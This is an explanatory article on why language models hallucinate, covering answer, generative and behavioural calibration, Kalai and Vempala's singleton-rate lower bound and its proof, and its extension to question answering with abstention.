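# Is hallucination a removable defect or a consequence of calibrated prediction?

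## What do hallucination, calibration and abstention mean?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These statements are often fluent and specific, so readers miss the errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research full of nonexistent court cases that they had thought were real. Researchers disagree about whether better training can remove such errors or whether the errors follow from the way the models learn. Much of the disagreement depends on what "calibration" means, and the word has three meanings in this literature.

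### How a language model learns

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. It works from left to right, so the probability of a sentence is a product:

p̂(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The same probabilities can be used to predict text or to write it. To write, a computer draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can sensibly suggest either "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something false, because very few of the possible combinations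 of person, food, place and day ever happened.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to fit a very large body of text. The quantity it tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = average of −log p̂(x), over passages x from the training distribution p

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1/100. The model therefore does best when its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

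Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai at MIT, lists fewer hallucinations among the goals of this stage. Because post-training has goals other than low cross-entropy, it can also change how well the model's probabilities match the text.

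### False of the world, or false to a document

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These answers are hallucinations in the plain sense because they are factually false.

In an older usage, a hallucination is a statement that a given document does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. In one of the paper's examples, a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations according to the article but exceeded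 them according to the summary.

The same answer can meet one standard and fail the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when a supplied document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding. The answer is correct about the world but unfaithful to the document. Liu and colleagues recommend that every test specify its reference world, how much of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their advice is sensible, given how the meanings of the terms have drifted. "Intrinsic" hallucinations usually contradict the supplied text, while "extrinsic" has meant both "unverifiable from the source" and "contrary to the training data or to reality". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) even follows a usage in which "factuality" means correctness about the world and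 "hallucination" covers only departures from the evidence the model was supposed to use.

The claim that some hallucination is unavoidable applies to false statements about the world, not to contradictions of a given document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document, since if a program can check responses against the document, it can discard the bad ones. No comparable check is available for a birthday that was not in the model's training data.

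Liu and colleagues also want to narrow the term to errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They classify confident guesses by a model that has signs of its own uncertainty separately, as errors of incentive. But their formal definition depends only on the output, and counts any response with at least one claim that is false in the reference world, so a wrongly guessed birthday qualifies. This broader definition is also more practical, since a user who receives a false date cannot tell which internal state produced it.

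### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Some facts follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can determine that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that pair never appeared in its training data. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Many people would call such a mistake an arithmetic or reasoning error rather than a hallucination. Models do make these mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that writes out its reasoning first, avoids the error by spelling the word letter by letter and finds one D.

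A birthday is an arbitrary fact. No rule predicts it, so a model cannot work it out without having been given it. OpenAI illustrates this with photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however advanced it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) formally define arbitrary facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. In their definition, the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, with equal probability for each and independently of every other question. Because the answers are independent, a complete list of everybody else's birthdays gives no help with the missing one.

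Real facts are seldom purely arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala don't count a person's lunch as an arbitrary fact if that person eats the same thing in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit. Arbitrary facts can also be widely repeated. No rule predicts Einstein's birthday, but many texts state it, and models seldom get it wrong.

### Three kinds of calibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when he says 30 percent, and likewise for every other probability he gives. This is a modest standard because, as Dawid pointed out, a forecaster could meet it by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, even though his forecasts would never distinguish a wet day from a dry one.

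**Answer calibration** applies Dawid's test to questions. Of the answers a model gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should be right. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to the answer or a figure it states in words. A model can have good answer calibration however many of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues (2025) show this with two extreme cases. A model that gives only wrong answers has no calibration error if its stated confidence in each is zero, while a model that gives only right answers with the same stated confidence has a calibration error of 100 percent.

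Kalai and Vempala introduced **generative calibration**, which is defined as follows. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces the statement y, and p(y) the probability of y in the distribution from which the training text came. The model is calibrated if, for each value z, the average of p(y) over all statements with g(y) = z is also z. Suppose a calibrated model produces exactly a thousand statements with probability 1 in 100,000 each. Together, they make up 1 percent of the statements in real text. Since calibration constrains only the average, some of the thousand may be more common than 1 in 100,000, and others may never occur in real text because they are false.

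Kalai and Vempala measure calibration over statements because people can word one fact in many ways, and because calibration over single tokens is too easy to achieve. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated over tokens but mostly write gibberish. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute difference between g(y) and the group's average p. It lies between 0 and 1.

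**Behavioural calibration** is about when a model answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose to state a threshold t along with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. A behaviourally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstains. It never has to report a number. An auditor can test it by comparing its correct and wrong answers at different thresholds.

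### One unknown birthday

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. The model has no reason to prefer any day of the year, so it gives each a probability of 1/365 (ignoring leap years). If it names a day, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

Answer calibration requires only that a model guessing a day of the year have 1/365 confidence in its answer. Over many such questions, about one answer in 365 is right, so the model is calibrated even though almost all its answers are false. The user sees only the date, not the confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could add that it is "1/365 certain", but people don't normally talk that way.

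Whether a model is generatively calibrated depends on what people write. Suppose a fraction α of the replies to this question in real text give the true date, and the rest say that the date is unknown. A model that has learned this pattern but not the date will abstain with probability 1 − α and give each day probability α/365. It is perfectly calibrated because the 365 dates form one group, and their total probability in real text is α (all of it on the true birthday), which averages to α/365 per date, as in the model. The model states a false birthday 49.9 percent of the time if half the replies in real text are abstentions, and 99.7 percent of the time if none are. A model that always abstained would never state a false birthday, but it would be miscalibrated by exactly α.

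Under behavioural calibration, the model should decline to answer at any threshold above 1/365. At a threshold of 0.5, naming a date has an expected score of about −0.995, compared with 0 for "I don't know". The model should name a date only when the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers.

Of the three, only generative calibration pushes the model to state falsehoods, and it is also the one that pretraining favours. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give a simple reason why pretraining favours a weak form of it. If the total probability the model gives to its more likely statements differed from their share of real text, scaling that probability towards that share would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training would tend to make this correction.

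### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Once a model may abstain, a question with a single right answer has three possible outcomes. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share that it declines. The three sum to one. OpenAI published these rates for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

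| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Measured over all questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many false answers. Measured over only the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini is more accurate, with 46 percent right compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. Readers therefore need to know which questions are in the denominator to interpret an accuracy figure.

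A model that abstains may decline a question it could have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal. The three rates do not measure how often this happens. We also cannot tell from the table how many correct answers are lost to abstention, because the two models it compares may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they guess.

### The dispute

Horokh and Rizzo describe two models that never hallucinate. One always outputs "I don't know", which makes it useless. The other reproduces the distribution of error-free text perfectly, which would require far more text than anyone has. The argument is therefore about the models in between.

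Kalai and Vempala proved that a generatively calibrated model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can decline to answer. Kalai is an author on both sides, and the two positions are compatible, because a model that declines to answer more often than people do in real text is no longer generatively calibrated. Kalai and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Liu and colleagues find abstention less satisfactory. In their example, a program that operates a web page has no record of the "Submit" button. It can avoid a false statement by admitting that it is unsure how to go on, but the form still isn't sent. The open question is how far a model can reduce its false statements, by declining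 or through some change to its weights, before it starts to lose correct answers too.

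## Why would a well-calibrated model state falsehoods about rare facts?

Any body of training text leaves out some facts that later text from the same source will state. A generatively calibrated model has to match that source, so it must give some probability to statements that are absent from its training data. If the training data don't indicate which of these statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, then nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala used this reasoning to prove a lower bound on the rate of false statements. The bound is close to the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents.

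### Estimating what the training data lack

The missing mass is the probability that the next document will state a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but a good estimate is the fraction of training documents that state a singleton, meaning a fact found in no other document. Suppose ten documents state one fact each, with fact A in four of them, B in three, and C, D and E in one each. There are three singletons, so the estimate is 3/10. If we set aside each document in turn and look for its fact among the other nine, we find it for the seven documents about A and B but not for the three about C, D and E. In three cases out of ten, the document set aside would have added a new fact.

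This is called the Good-Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It works for any mixture of common and rare facts. On average it exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n, where n is the number of documents. The error on a single sample can be larger, but with 99 percent probability it is at most 3√(ln 400 / n). This bound is useless for ten documents, where it is larger than 1, but for a million documents it is about 0.007. The estimate covers only the total probability of the unseen facts, so the missing 30 percent in the example could be one common fact or thousands of obscure ones.

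### The setting

Kalai and Vempala chose conditions that favour the model. The training documents contain no errors, each states at most one fact, and the world does not change. The model writes without a prompt, so misleading questions cannot cause its mistakes. They expect the messiness of real text to add sources of error, though they concede that some of its features, such as several facts in one document, might lower the error rate.

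The plausible statements of some type, such as all possible claims about who ate what, where and when, can be divided into a set F of true statements and a set H of false ones. They can also be divided into a set O of statements observed in training and a set U of unobserved ones. As before, p(y) is the probability of a statement y in the source of the training text, and g(y) is its probability in the model's output. The probability of a set is the sum over its members. The missing mass, p(U), is therefore the total probability of unobserved statements in the source, and the hallucination rate, g(H), is the total probability of false statements in the model's output.

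The theorem treats the world as random. One draw fixes which statements are true and how often each appears in documents, and further independent draws produce the n training documents. The theorem would fail if the world were fixed, because some program would output only true statements if its author happened to build in the right ones.

Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a statement counts as true here only if the source has some probability of producing it. When a model is trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct statement counts as a hallucination if Wikipedia would never contain it.

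Write p̄(y) for the average of p over the statements that the model produces with the same probability as y. The half-sum that measures miscalibration is then the total-variation distance between g and p̄, which is also the largest gap between the two on any set of statements:

Mis(g, p) = max over sets S of |g(S) − p̄(S)|

This form is more useful in the proof because it applies directly to the set of unseen statements. A model that produces every plausible statement with equal probability has zero miscalibration, but almost everything it writes is false.

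### Sparsity and regularity

Two assumptions do most of the work. Sparsity means that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts:

|F| ≤ e^(−s) |H|

With 100,000 false statements for each true one, s is about 11.5. Facts about what people ate for lunch are plausibly this sparse. If a town has 500 restaurants and 200 dishes, each person's lunch on a given day has 100,000 possible descriptions, and only one is true.

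Regularity means that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true, or which are common. For any two unseen statements y and y′,

Pr[y ∈ F | training data] = Pr[y′ ∈ F | training data]

E[p(y) | training data] = E[p(y′) | training data]

where Pr is a probability and E an expected value over the possible worlds that fit the data. Some facts may still be far more common than others. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, a random draw picks the facts, puts them in random order and makes their frequencies fall off along a power law, so that a few facts dominate the text. The assumption holds because nothing in the data shows where an unseen statement stands in that order.

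### The bound

Under these assumptions, for any training method and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

g(H) ≥ singleton rate − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The last two terms account for a possible shortage of falsehoods and for sampling error. No term depends on the model's architecture or size, so a better network trained on the same documents has the same lower bound unless it is less calibrated.

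Kalai and Vempala's introduction restates the result for 99 percent confidence, but its constants are inconsistent. The displayed formula has 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods and a final term of 7/√n, while the text below it gives the constant as 60 and, in the preprint, the final term as 6/√n. The displayed formula is correct, since setting δ = 0.01 in the theorem gives 3/0.01 = 300 and √(6 ln 600) ≈ 6.2, which is below 7. The 60 is 3/0.05, the right figure for 95 percent confidence. The conference version has 7/√n in both places but keeps the 60.

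### The proof

The proof fixes the training data first. That settles the model g, while the truth of each unseen statement remains random. Every statement in the training data is true, so all the falsehoods lie in U, and

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

The model's rate of false statements is its rate of new statements, g(U), minus its rate of new statements that are true, g(F ∩ U). We still need to show that g(U) is large and g(F ∩ U) is small.

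Calibration makes g(U) large. By the definition of miscalibration, g(U) ≥ p̄(U) − Mis(g, p), so it remains to show that p̄(U) is not much smaller than the missing mass p(U). Averaging moves probability from unseen statements to observed ones only within a group that contains both, and each observed statement gains at most the average probability of the group's unseen members. The expected loss is therefore at most the number of observed statements times the largest expected probability of an unseen one. Under regularity, all unseen statements have the same expected probability, which is at most 1/|U|, so the expected loss is at most |O|/|U|. Every observed statement is a fact and every falsehood is unseen, so this is at most |F|/|H|, which sparsity limits to e^(−s).

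Regularity and sparsity also make g(F ∩ U) small. Its expected value is the sum, over unseen statements y, of g(y) times the chance that y is true. That chance is the same for every unseen statement and is at most e^(−s), so spreading probability over many of them is no more likely to produce a true statement than concentrating it on one.

The two losses together have an expected value of at most 2e^(−s). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds its mean divided by ε with probability at most ε. Setting ε = 2δ/3 shows that the combined loss exceeds 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces p(U) with the singleton rate, which introduces the square-root term and adds δ/3 to the failure probability.

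Lunches are not quite regular, because once a document reports what Alexa ate on Tuesday, every other account of that meal becomes impossible, while all accounts of an unreported meal stay equally likely. Kalai and Vempala handle such cases with a looser assumption, which lets an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true, and up to r times as common, as the average unseen statement. The sparsity term then grows by a factor of r. For lunches, they show only that r is at most the number of people times the number of days, and a value that large would make the bound useless. The actual loss is smaller, because the proof uses regularity only to cap the probabilities of unseen statements, and impossible statements never exceed the cap. If documents report all meals equally often, each unseen account has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, and the original sparsity term still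 applies.

The assumption that expected frequencies are equal matters more. Without it, Kalai and Vempala's sparsity term grows by a factor of n, the number of documents, so with a million documents the bound would be useless at any realistic sparsity. Das and Srivastava have since removed that dependence on n with a bound based on how often the model generates something new.

### How close the floor is to the truth

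Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the floor much above that rate. The model memorises the training facts and outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random observed fact otherwise. In the ten-document example, it would produce each of the five known facts with probability 0.14 and an unseen statement with probability 0.3.

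This model assigns at most two different probabilities, one shared by all observed statements and one shared by all unseen statements. Its miscalibration is therefore at most the error of the Good-Turing estimate, and its hallucination rate cannot exceed the singleton rate. It is a poor language model because it produces a fact seen once as often as a fact seen a thousand times, and Kalai and Vempala do not claim otherwise.

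They also show that good prediction alone does not force a model to state falsehoods. Any model can be altered so that 99 percent of the time it writes only the word "yay", and otherwise writes what it would have written before. The altered model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time. Its cross-entropy loss rises by at most 4.6 per document, which equals the loss on a single token to which a model had given probability 1/100. This increase is small compared with the total loss on a long document, so by this measure the altered model predicts almost as well as the original. But it is badly miscalibrated, because real documents seldom consist only of "yay".

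### A million documents

Suppose a million documents each report one lunch, and 200,000 of the lunches appear exactly once, for a singleton rate of 20 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the sampling term is 6.2/1,000, or about 0.006. With 100,000 false accounts for each true one, the sparsity term is 300/100,000, or 0.003. Subtracting both terms from the singleton rate shows that a perfectly calibrated model must make up at least 19.1 percent of the lunches it reports. This floor drops to 14.1 percent for a model with a miscalibration of 0.05, and there is no floor at 0.2.

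The floor depends heavily on how many falsehoods there are for each fact. These are the values for a calibrated model, the same million documents and the same 20 percent singleton rate:

| False statements per true one | Floor at 99% confidence | Floor at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| 10,000 | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | none | 16.5% |
| 364 | none | 11.3% |

Kalai and Vempala doubt that singletons become rare in a large enough corpus, because developers work hard to remove duplicate documents and because, in many natural collections with power-law frequencies, a constant share of the items appears only once however large the collection grows. The minutes of a public meeting, for example, may well record things that appear nowhere else.

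### Birthdays

The last row of the table is the birthday case, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. At 99 percent confidence, the sparsity term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound is informative only if more than 82 percent of the documents state a birthday that appears nowhere else. At a singleton rate of 20 percent, the bound is about −0.63, which is uninformative because a hallucination rate cannot be negative. The theorem as stated in Kalai and Vempala's introduction therefore does not cover the standard example of an arbitrary fact.

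The weakness comes from the proof technique. Markov's inequality uses only an average, so the bound must allow for the model guessing very well in a small share of worlds, and requiring 99 percent confidence multiplies that allowance by 100. At 90 percent confidence the term drops to 30/364, about 0.08, which is why the table shows a floor of 11.3 percent (assuming that documents mention everyone equally often). A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also covers questions and abstentions, has 2/364 in place of 300/364. Their often-quoted example, in which a 20 percent singleton rate for birthdays leads to errors on at least 20 percent of them, depends on this later theorem.

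### Repeated facts and invented citations

The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear often in the training data. If one document in 100,000 mentions a certain fact, a million documents will contain about ten mentions, and the chance that none of them mentions it is about 0.005 percent. The bound also doesn't apply to systematic facts, such as those of arithmetic, because regularity does not hold for them. Kalai and Vempala extend the bound to several types of fact at once, each with its own singleton rate, so a model's minimum hallucination rate can be high for lunches and almost zero for capital cities.

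Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala conclude that their statistical argument does not require a model to produce them. The argument applies to facts that appear only once in the training data, and few references do, apart from very recent ones. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on a university web page and in several indexes.

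*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who had two early ChatGPT models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent, often by attaching a fictitious title to real authors. A shortcoming of the model explains the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 more easily than missing information does.

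One possible explanation is limited capacity. The theorem treats a fact as learned after a single appearance in the training data, but a real network must store an enormous number of facts in a fixed set of weights. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) used citation counts as a proxy for how often a reference appears in training data, and found near-verbatim recall only beyond about 1,000 citations. A second study by Niimi, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), found that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the citation count, with a bend at about 90 citations and a plateau near 1,200. The model learned titles and first authors first, needed far more repetition to learn journals and numerical details, and had hardly learned publication years at all. Citation counts are only a rough proxy, but these thresholds are so far above one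 or two that singletons cannot be the main explanation.

*HALoGEN* (2025) traces hallucinated statements back to pretraining data and sorts them into three groups. In the first, the data contained the correct fact. In the second, the data contained an incorrect version, or one that was true only in its original context. In the third, the data contained neither, and the model over-generalised. Kalai and Vempala's theorem accounts only for errors about facts missing from the data. Where the correct fact was present, a model could in principle state it without losing any calibration. Kalai and Vempala therefore recommend letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from its own training data.

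### Facts that a model can infer

Regularity is the assumption most open to challenge. It holds when the training text gives no basis for ranking unseen statements by plausibility, so it depends on the world and the data rather than on the model. The assumption is nearly right for birthdays but plainly wrong for many other facts, where language models use patterns in the training text to judge which unseen statements are more plausible.

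Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on new facts about people with invented names. The training text included the city where each person lived, but the language spoken by only a fifth of them. For the remaining people, the researchers ranked all the candidate languages by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. When the cities and languages were paired as in reality, such as Paris with French, the average rank of the expected language was between 0.00 and 0.13. The models had inferred facts that were not in any document, and as few as four complete examples of each pair were enough.

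When the same experiment used pairs with no basis in reality, such as Paris with Japanese or a country with a programming language, the models usually still extended the pattern to new people, though less reliably, with average ranks from 0.15 to 4.55. A model could therefore learn from a few coincidences to infer from where someone lives that he codes in Java. A trained model spreads its probability unevenly over unseen statements, favoring those that fit the patterns in its data. Whether this produces more truths or more falsehoods depends on whether those patterns hold outside the data.

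Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that strict regularity caps the expected probability of stating an unseen truth at roughly e^(−s) for any learning method, which would make scientific discovery almost impossible. They therefore separate out a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. Each of these has a chance between α and β of being true, and strict regularity applies only to the other unseen statements. On the frontier, the expected ratio of new truths to new falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one falsehood per discovery.

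The researchers tested this by training two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given elements and properties, using a database snapshot from November 2024. The models recovered some formulas that entered the database only later, so they could produce correct formulas they had not seen. On held-out materials from the original snapshot, a larger share of singletons (combinations of elements that occurred only once) in the training set led one of the models to produce more correct new formulas and more wrong ones. Two features of the test weaken its connection to the theorem. A singleton may closely resemble other materials in the data, and the researchers counted only exact matches with the recorded formula as correct, so some of the "wrong" answers may be real materials.

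Inference of this kind lowers the minimum rate of falsehoods but doesn't eliminate it. If each unseen statement has at most a probability β of being true, then on average at least a fraction 1 − β of the model's new statements are false. A calibrated model that says something new 20 percent of the time would state falsehoods at least 10 percent of the time if β were one half. For the birthdays of people absent from the data, β is 1/365, so the minimum is almost the full 20 percent. In fields with more structure, it could be anywhere in between, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate.

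## Does the result hold when a model is asked questions and may say "I don't know"?

The 2024 bound applies to a model that writes without a prompt and always states something. Most people instead ask language models questions, so Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Even if "I don't know" counts as a valid answer to every question, a calibrated model still gets arbitrary facts wrong at close to the singleton rate. Their proof relates answering questions to the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid, which also explains errors unrelated to rare facts.

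### Turning a language model into a classifier

The plausible answers to a question divide into a set V of valid answers and a set E of errors. For a birthday, V contains the true date and "I don't know", and E contains the other 364 dates. As before, g is the model's probability for an answer, and p is the answer's share of the text that the training data came from. The model's error rate is g(E), and p(E) = 0 because that text has no errors.

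Now consider a test. With even odds, we draw an answer either from the real text or at random from E, and a classifier has to label it valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job. We look up the probability that the model gives to the answer, and label the answer valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors (so 1/364 for a birthday). Let m be the rate at which these labels are wrong. Then for every model and every error-free source,

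g(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the absolute difference between g and p on the set of answers above the threshold.

In the earlier example of the unknown birthday, suppose half the replies in real text are "I don't know". A calibrated model that has never seen the date abstains half the time and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/730. "I don't know" is above the threshold and every date is below it, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the true one. The true date comes up in a quarter of the tests, so m = 1/4. The model and the text abstain equally often, so δ = 0. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore 2/4 − 2/364, or 49.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 49.9 percent.

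With many questions, the rates become averages over the questions people ask. The threshold and the middle term both use the smallest number of possible errors for any question, and the middle term also uses the largest number of valid answers for any question.

This theorem holds without assuming a random world, sparsity, regularity or a particular type of network, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to models that search the web or reason before they answer. However, it gives no floor until somebody shows that m is large. For spelling, m is close to zero, because a decent model gives "Greetings" a far higher probability than "Greatings". For birthdays absent from the training data, m is as large as it would be if the model were guessing.

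### The proof

Call the answers above the threshold A and the remaining answers B.

The classifier's mistakes in A are the errors it accepts. Each error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because half the draws come from E and all errors are equally likely. The model produces each error in A with probability above 1/|E|, because A contains only responses above that threshold. So the model's probability of producing an error in A is at least twice the classifier's probability of making a mistake there.

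In B, the classifier's mistakes are the valid answers it rejects. These have probability p(B)/2, and twice that is p(B). Since g and p differ by δ on A, they also differ by δ on B, so the model gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid answers, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the results for A and B gives the theorem.

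The part about B follows the same reasoning as the 2024 bound, with answers below the threshold taking the place of unseen statements.

The bound is uninformative when a question has few wrong answers. For a true-or-false question with abstention allowed, |V|/|E| is 2, so the right-hand side is never positive.

### Why training makes δ small

δ is a weak form of generative calibration. Full generative calibration compares g with p within every group of equally probable statements, whereas δ compares them on a single set. Without prompts, δ can therefore never exceed the miscalibration that Kalai and Vempala defined. An auditor can estimate δ by checking how often training samples exceed the threshold and how often the model's own outputs do.

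A short calculation makes exact the earlier argument that pretraining favours this kind of calibration. Multiply the probability of every answer in A by a factor s, then shrink or stretch all the probabilities so that they sum to one again. For a single question, the cross-entropy loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 − g(A) + s g(A))

At s = 1 the slope of this function is g(A) − p(A), with absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, moving s slightly in one direction from 1 lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. With many questions and one shared s, the slope is the average of g(A) − p(A) over the questions. Excess probability on some questions can then cancel a shortfall on others, so δ can be zero even when the model is far off on both.

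Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the text gives it 0.7. The best factor is about 1.56, which raises the model's probability to 0.7 and lowers the loss by 0.022 per answer. By comparison, a token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss would fall by only about 0.0002. The argument is therefore good evidence that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but we can't use it to work out how close a particular model gets.

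It also assumes that the network can carry out the rescaling, which is harder than it looks from the formula. A network writes one token at a time, so to make a class of answers more likely, it must adjust the probabilities of its first token according to which answer each choice will probably lead to. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied this problem for answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They proved that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated exactly when no such rescaling would lower its loss. They also proved that a small addition to the network can do the rescaling, provided the network can already estimate, at each point in its reply, how likely it is to finish with a given answer. They had to assume that pretraining finds such improvements.

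Their experiments support the assumption. Across more than 650 tests on mathematics and factual questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion weights. As Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted, base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were not well calibrated, because such a model can't predict its final answer when it starts to write. These tests measured answer calibration, so they are only indirect evidence about δ. But the case for a small δ looks strongest for short factual questions, which include questions about birthdays.

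### Arbitrary facts with abstention allowed

To get a floor for birthdays, we need a value for m. Kalai and colleagues use the definition of arbitrary facts given earlier, in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data are N pairs of a question and a reply. The reply is the correct answer with probability α, which can differ between questions, and "I don't know" otherwise.

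A question is now a singleton if exactly one training pair gives an actual answer to it. If a birthday question appears three times, twice with "I don't know" and once with a date, it is a singleton. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, and N includes the abstentions. With probability at least 99 percent, any training method produces a model for which

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

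The proof depends on what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick". If no training pair answers a question, the model has no information about the answer, so we can treat the answer as if it were chosen at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts j of the 365 possible dates. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − j/365, and on average it accepts a fraction j/365 of the wrong dates. The test uses true answers and errors equally often, so the classifier is wrong half the time, whatever j is.

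This makes m at least about half the missing mass, here the probability that the next pair states an answer absent from the training data. The theorem doubles m, so the result is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

Because the questions are independent, this theorem has 2/364 for birthdays where the 2024 bound had 300/364. A lucky guess about one person's birthday doesn't help with the next person's, so the luck averages out over many questions.

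Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that does about as well as the floor allows. It memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions it abstains as often as the text does, and the rest of the time it picks a date at random. (It takes the rates of abstention as given, so it doesn't have to learn them.) Its error rate is at most

singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

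again with probability at least 99 percent. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ = 0, the two formulas give these values:

| Training examples | No calibrated model is below | Some calibrated model is at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no floor | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

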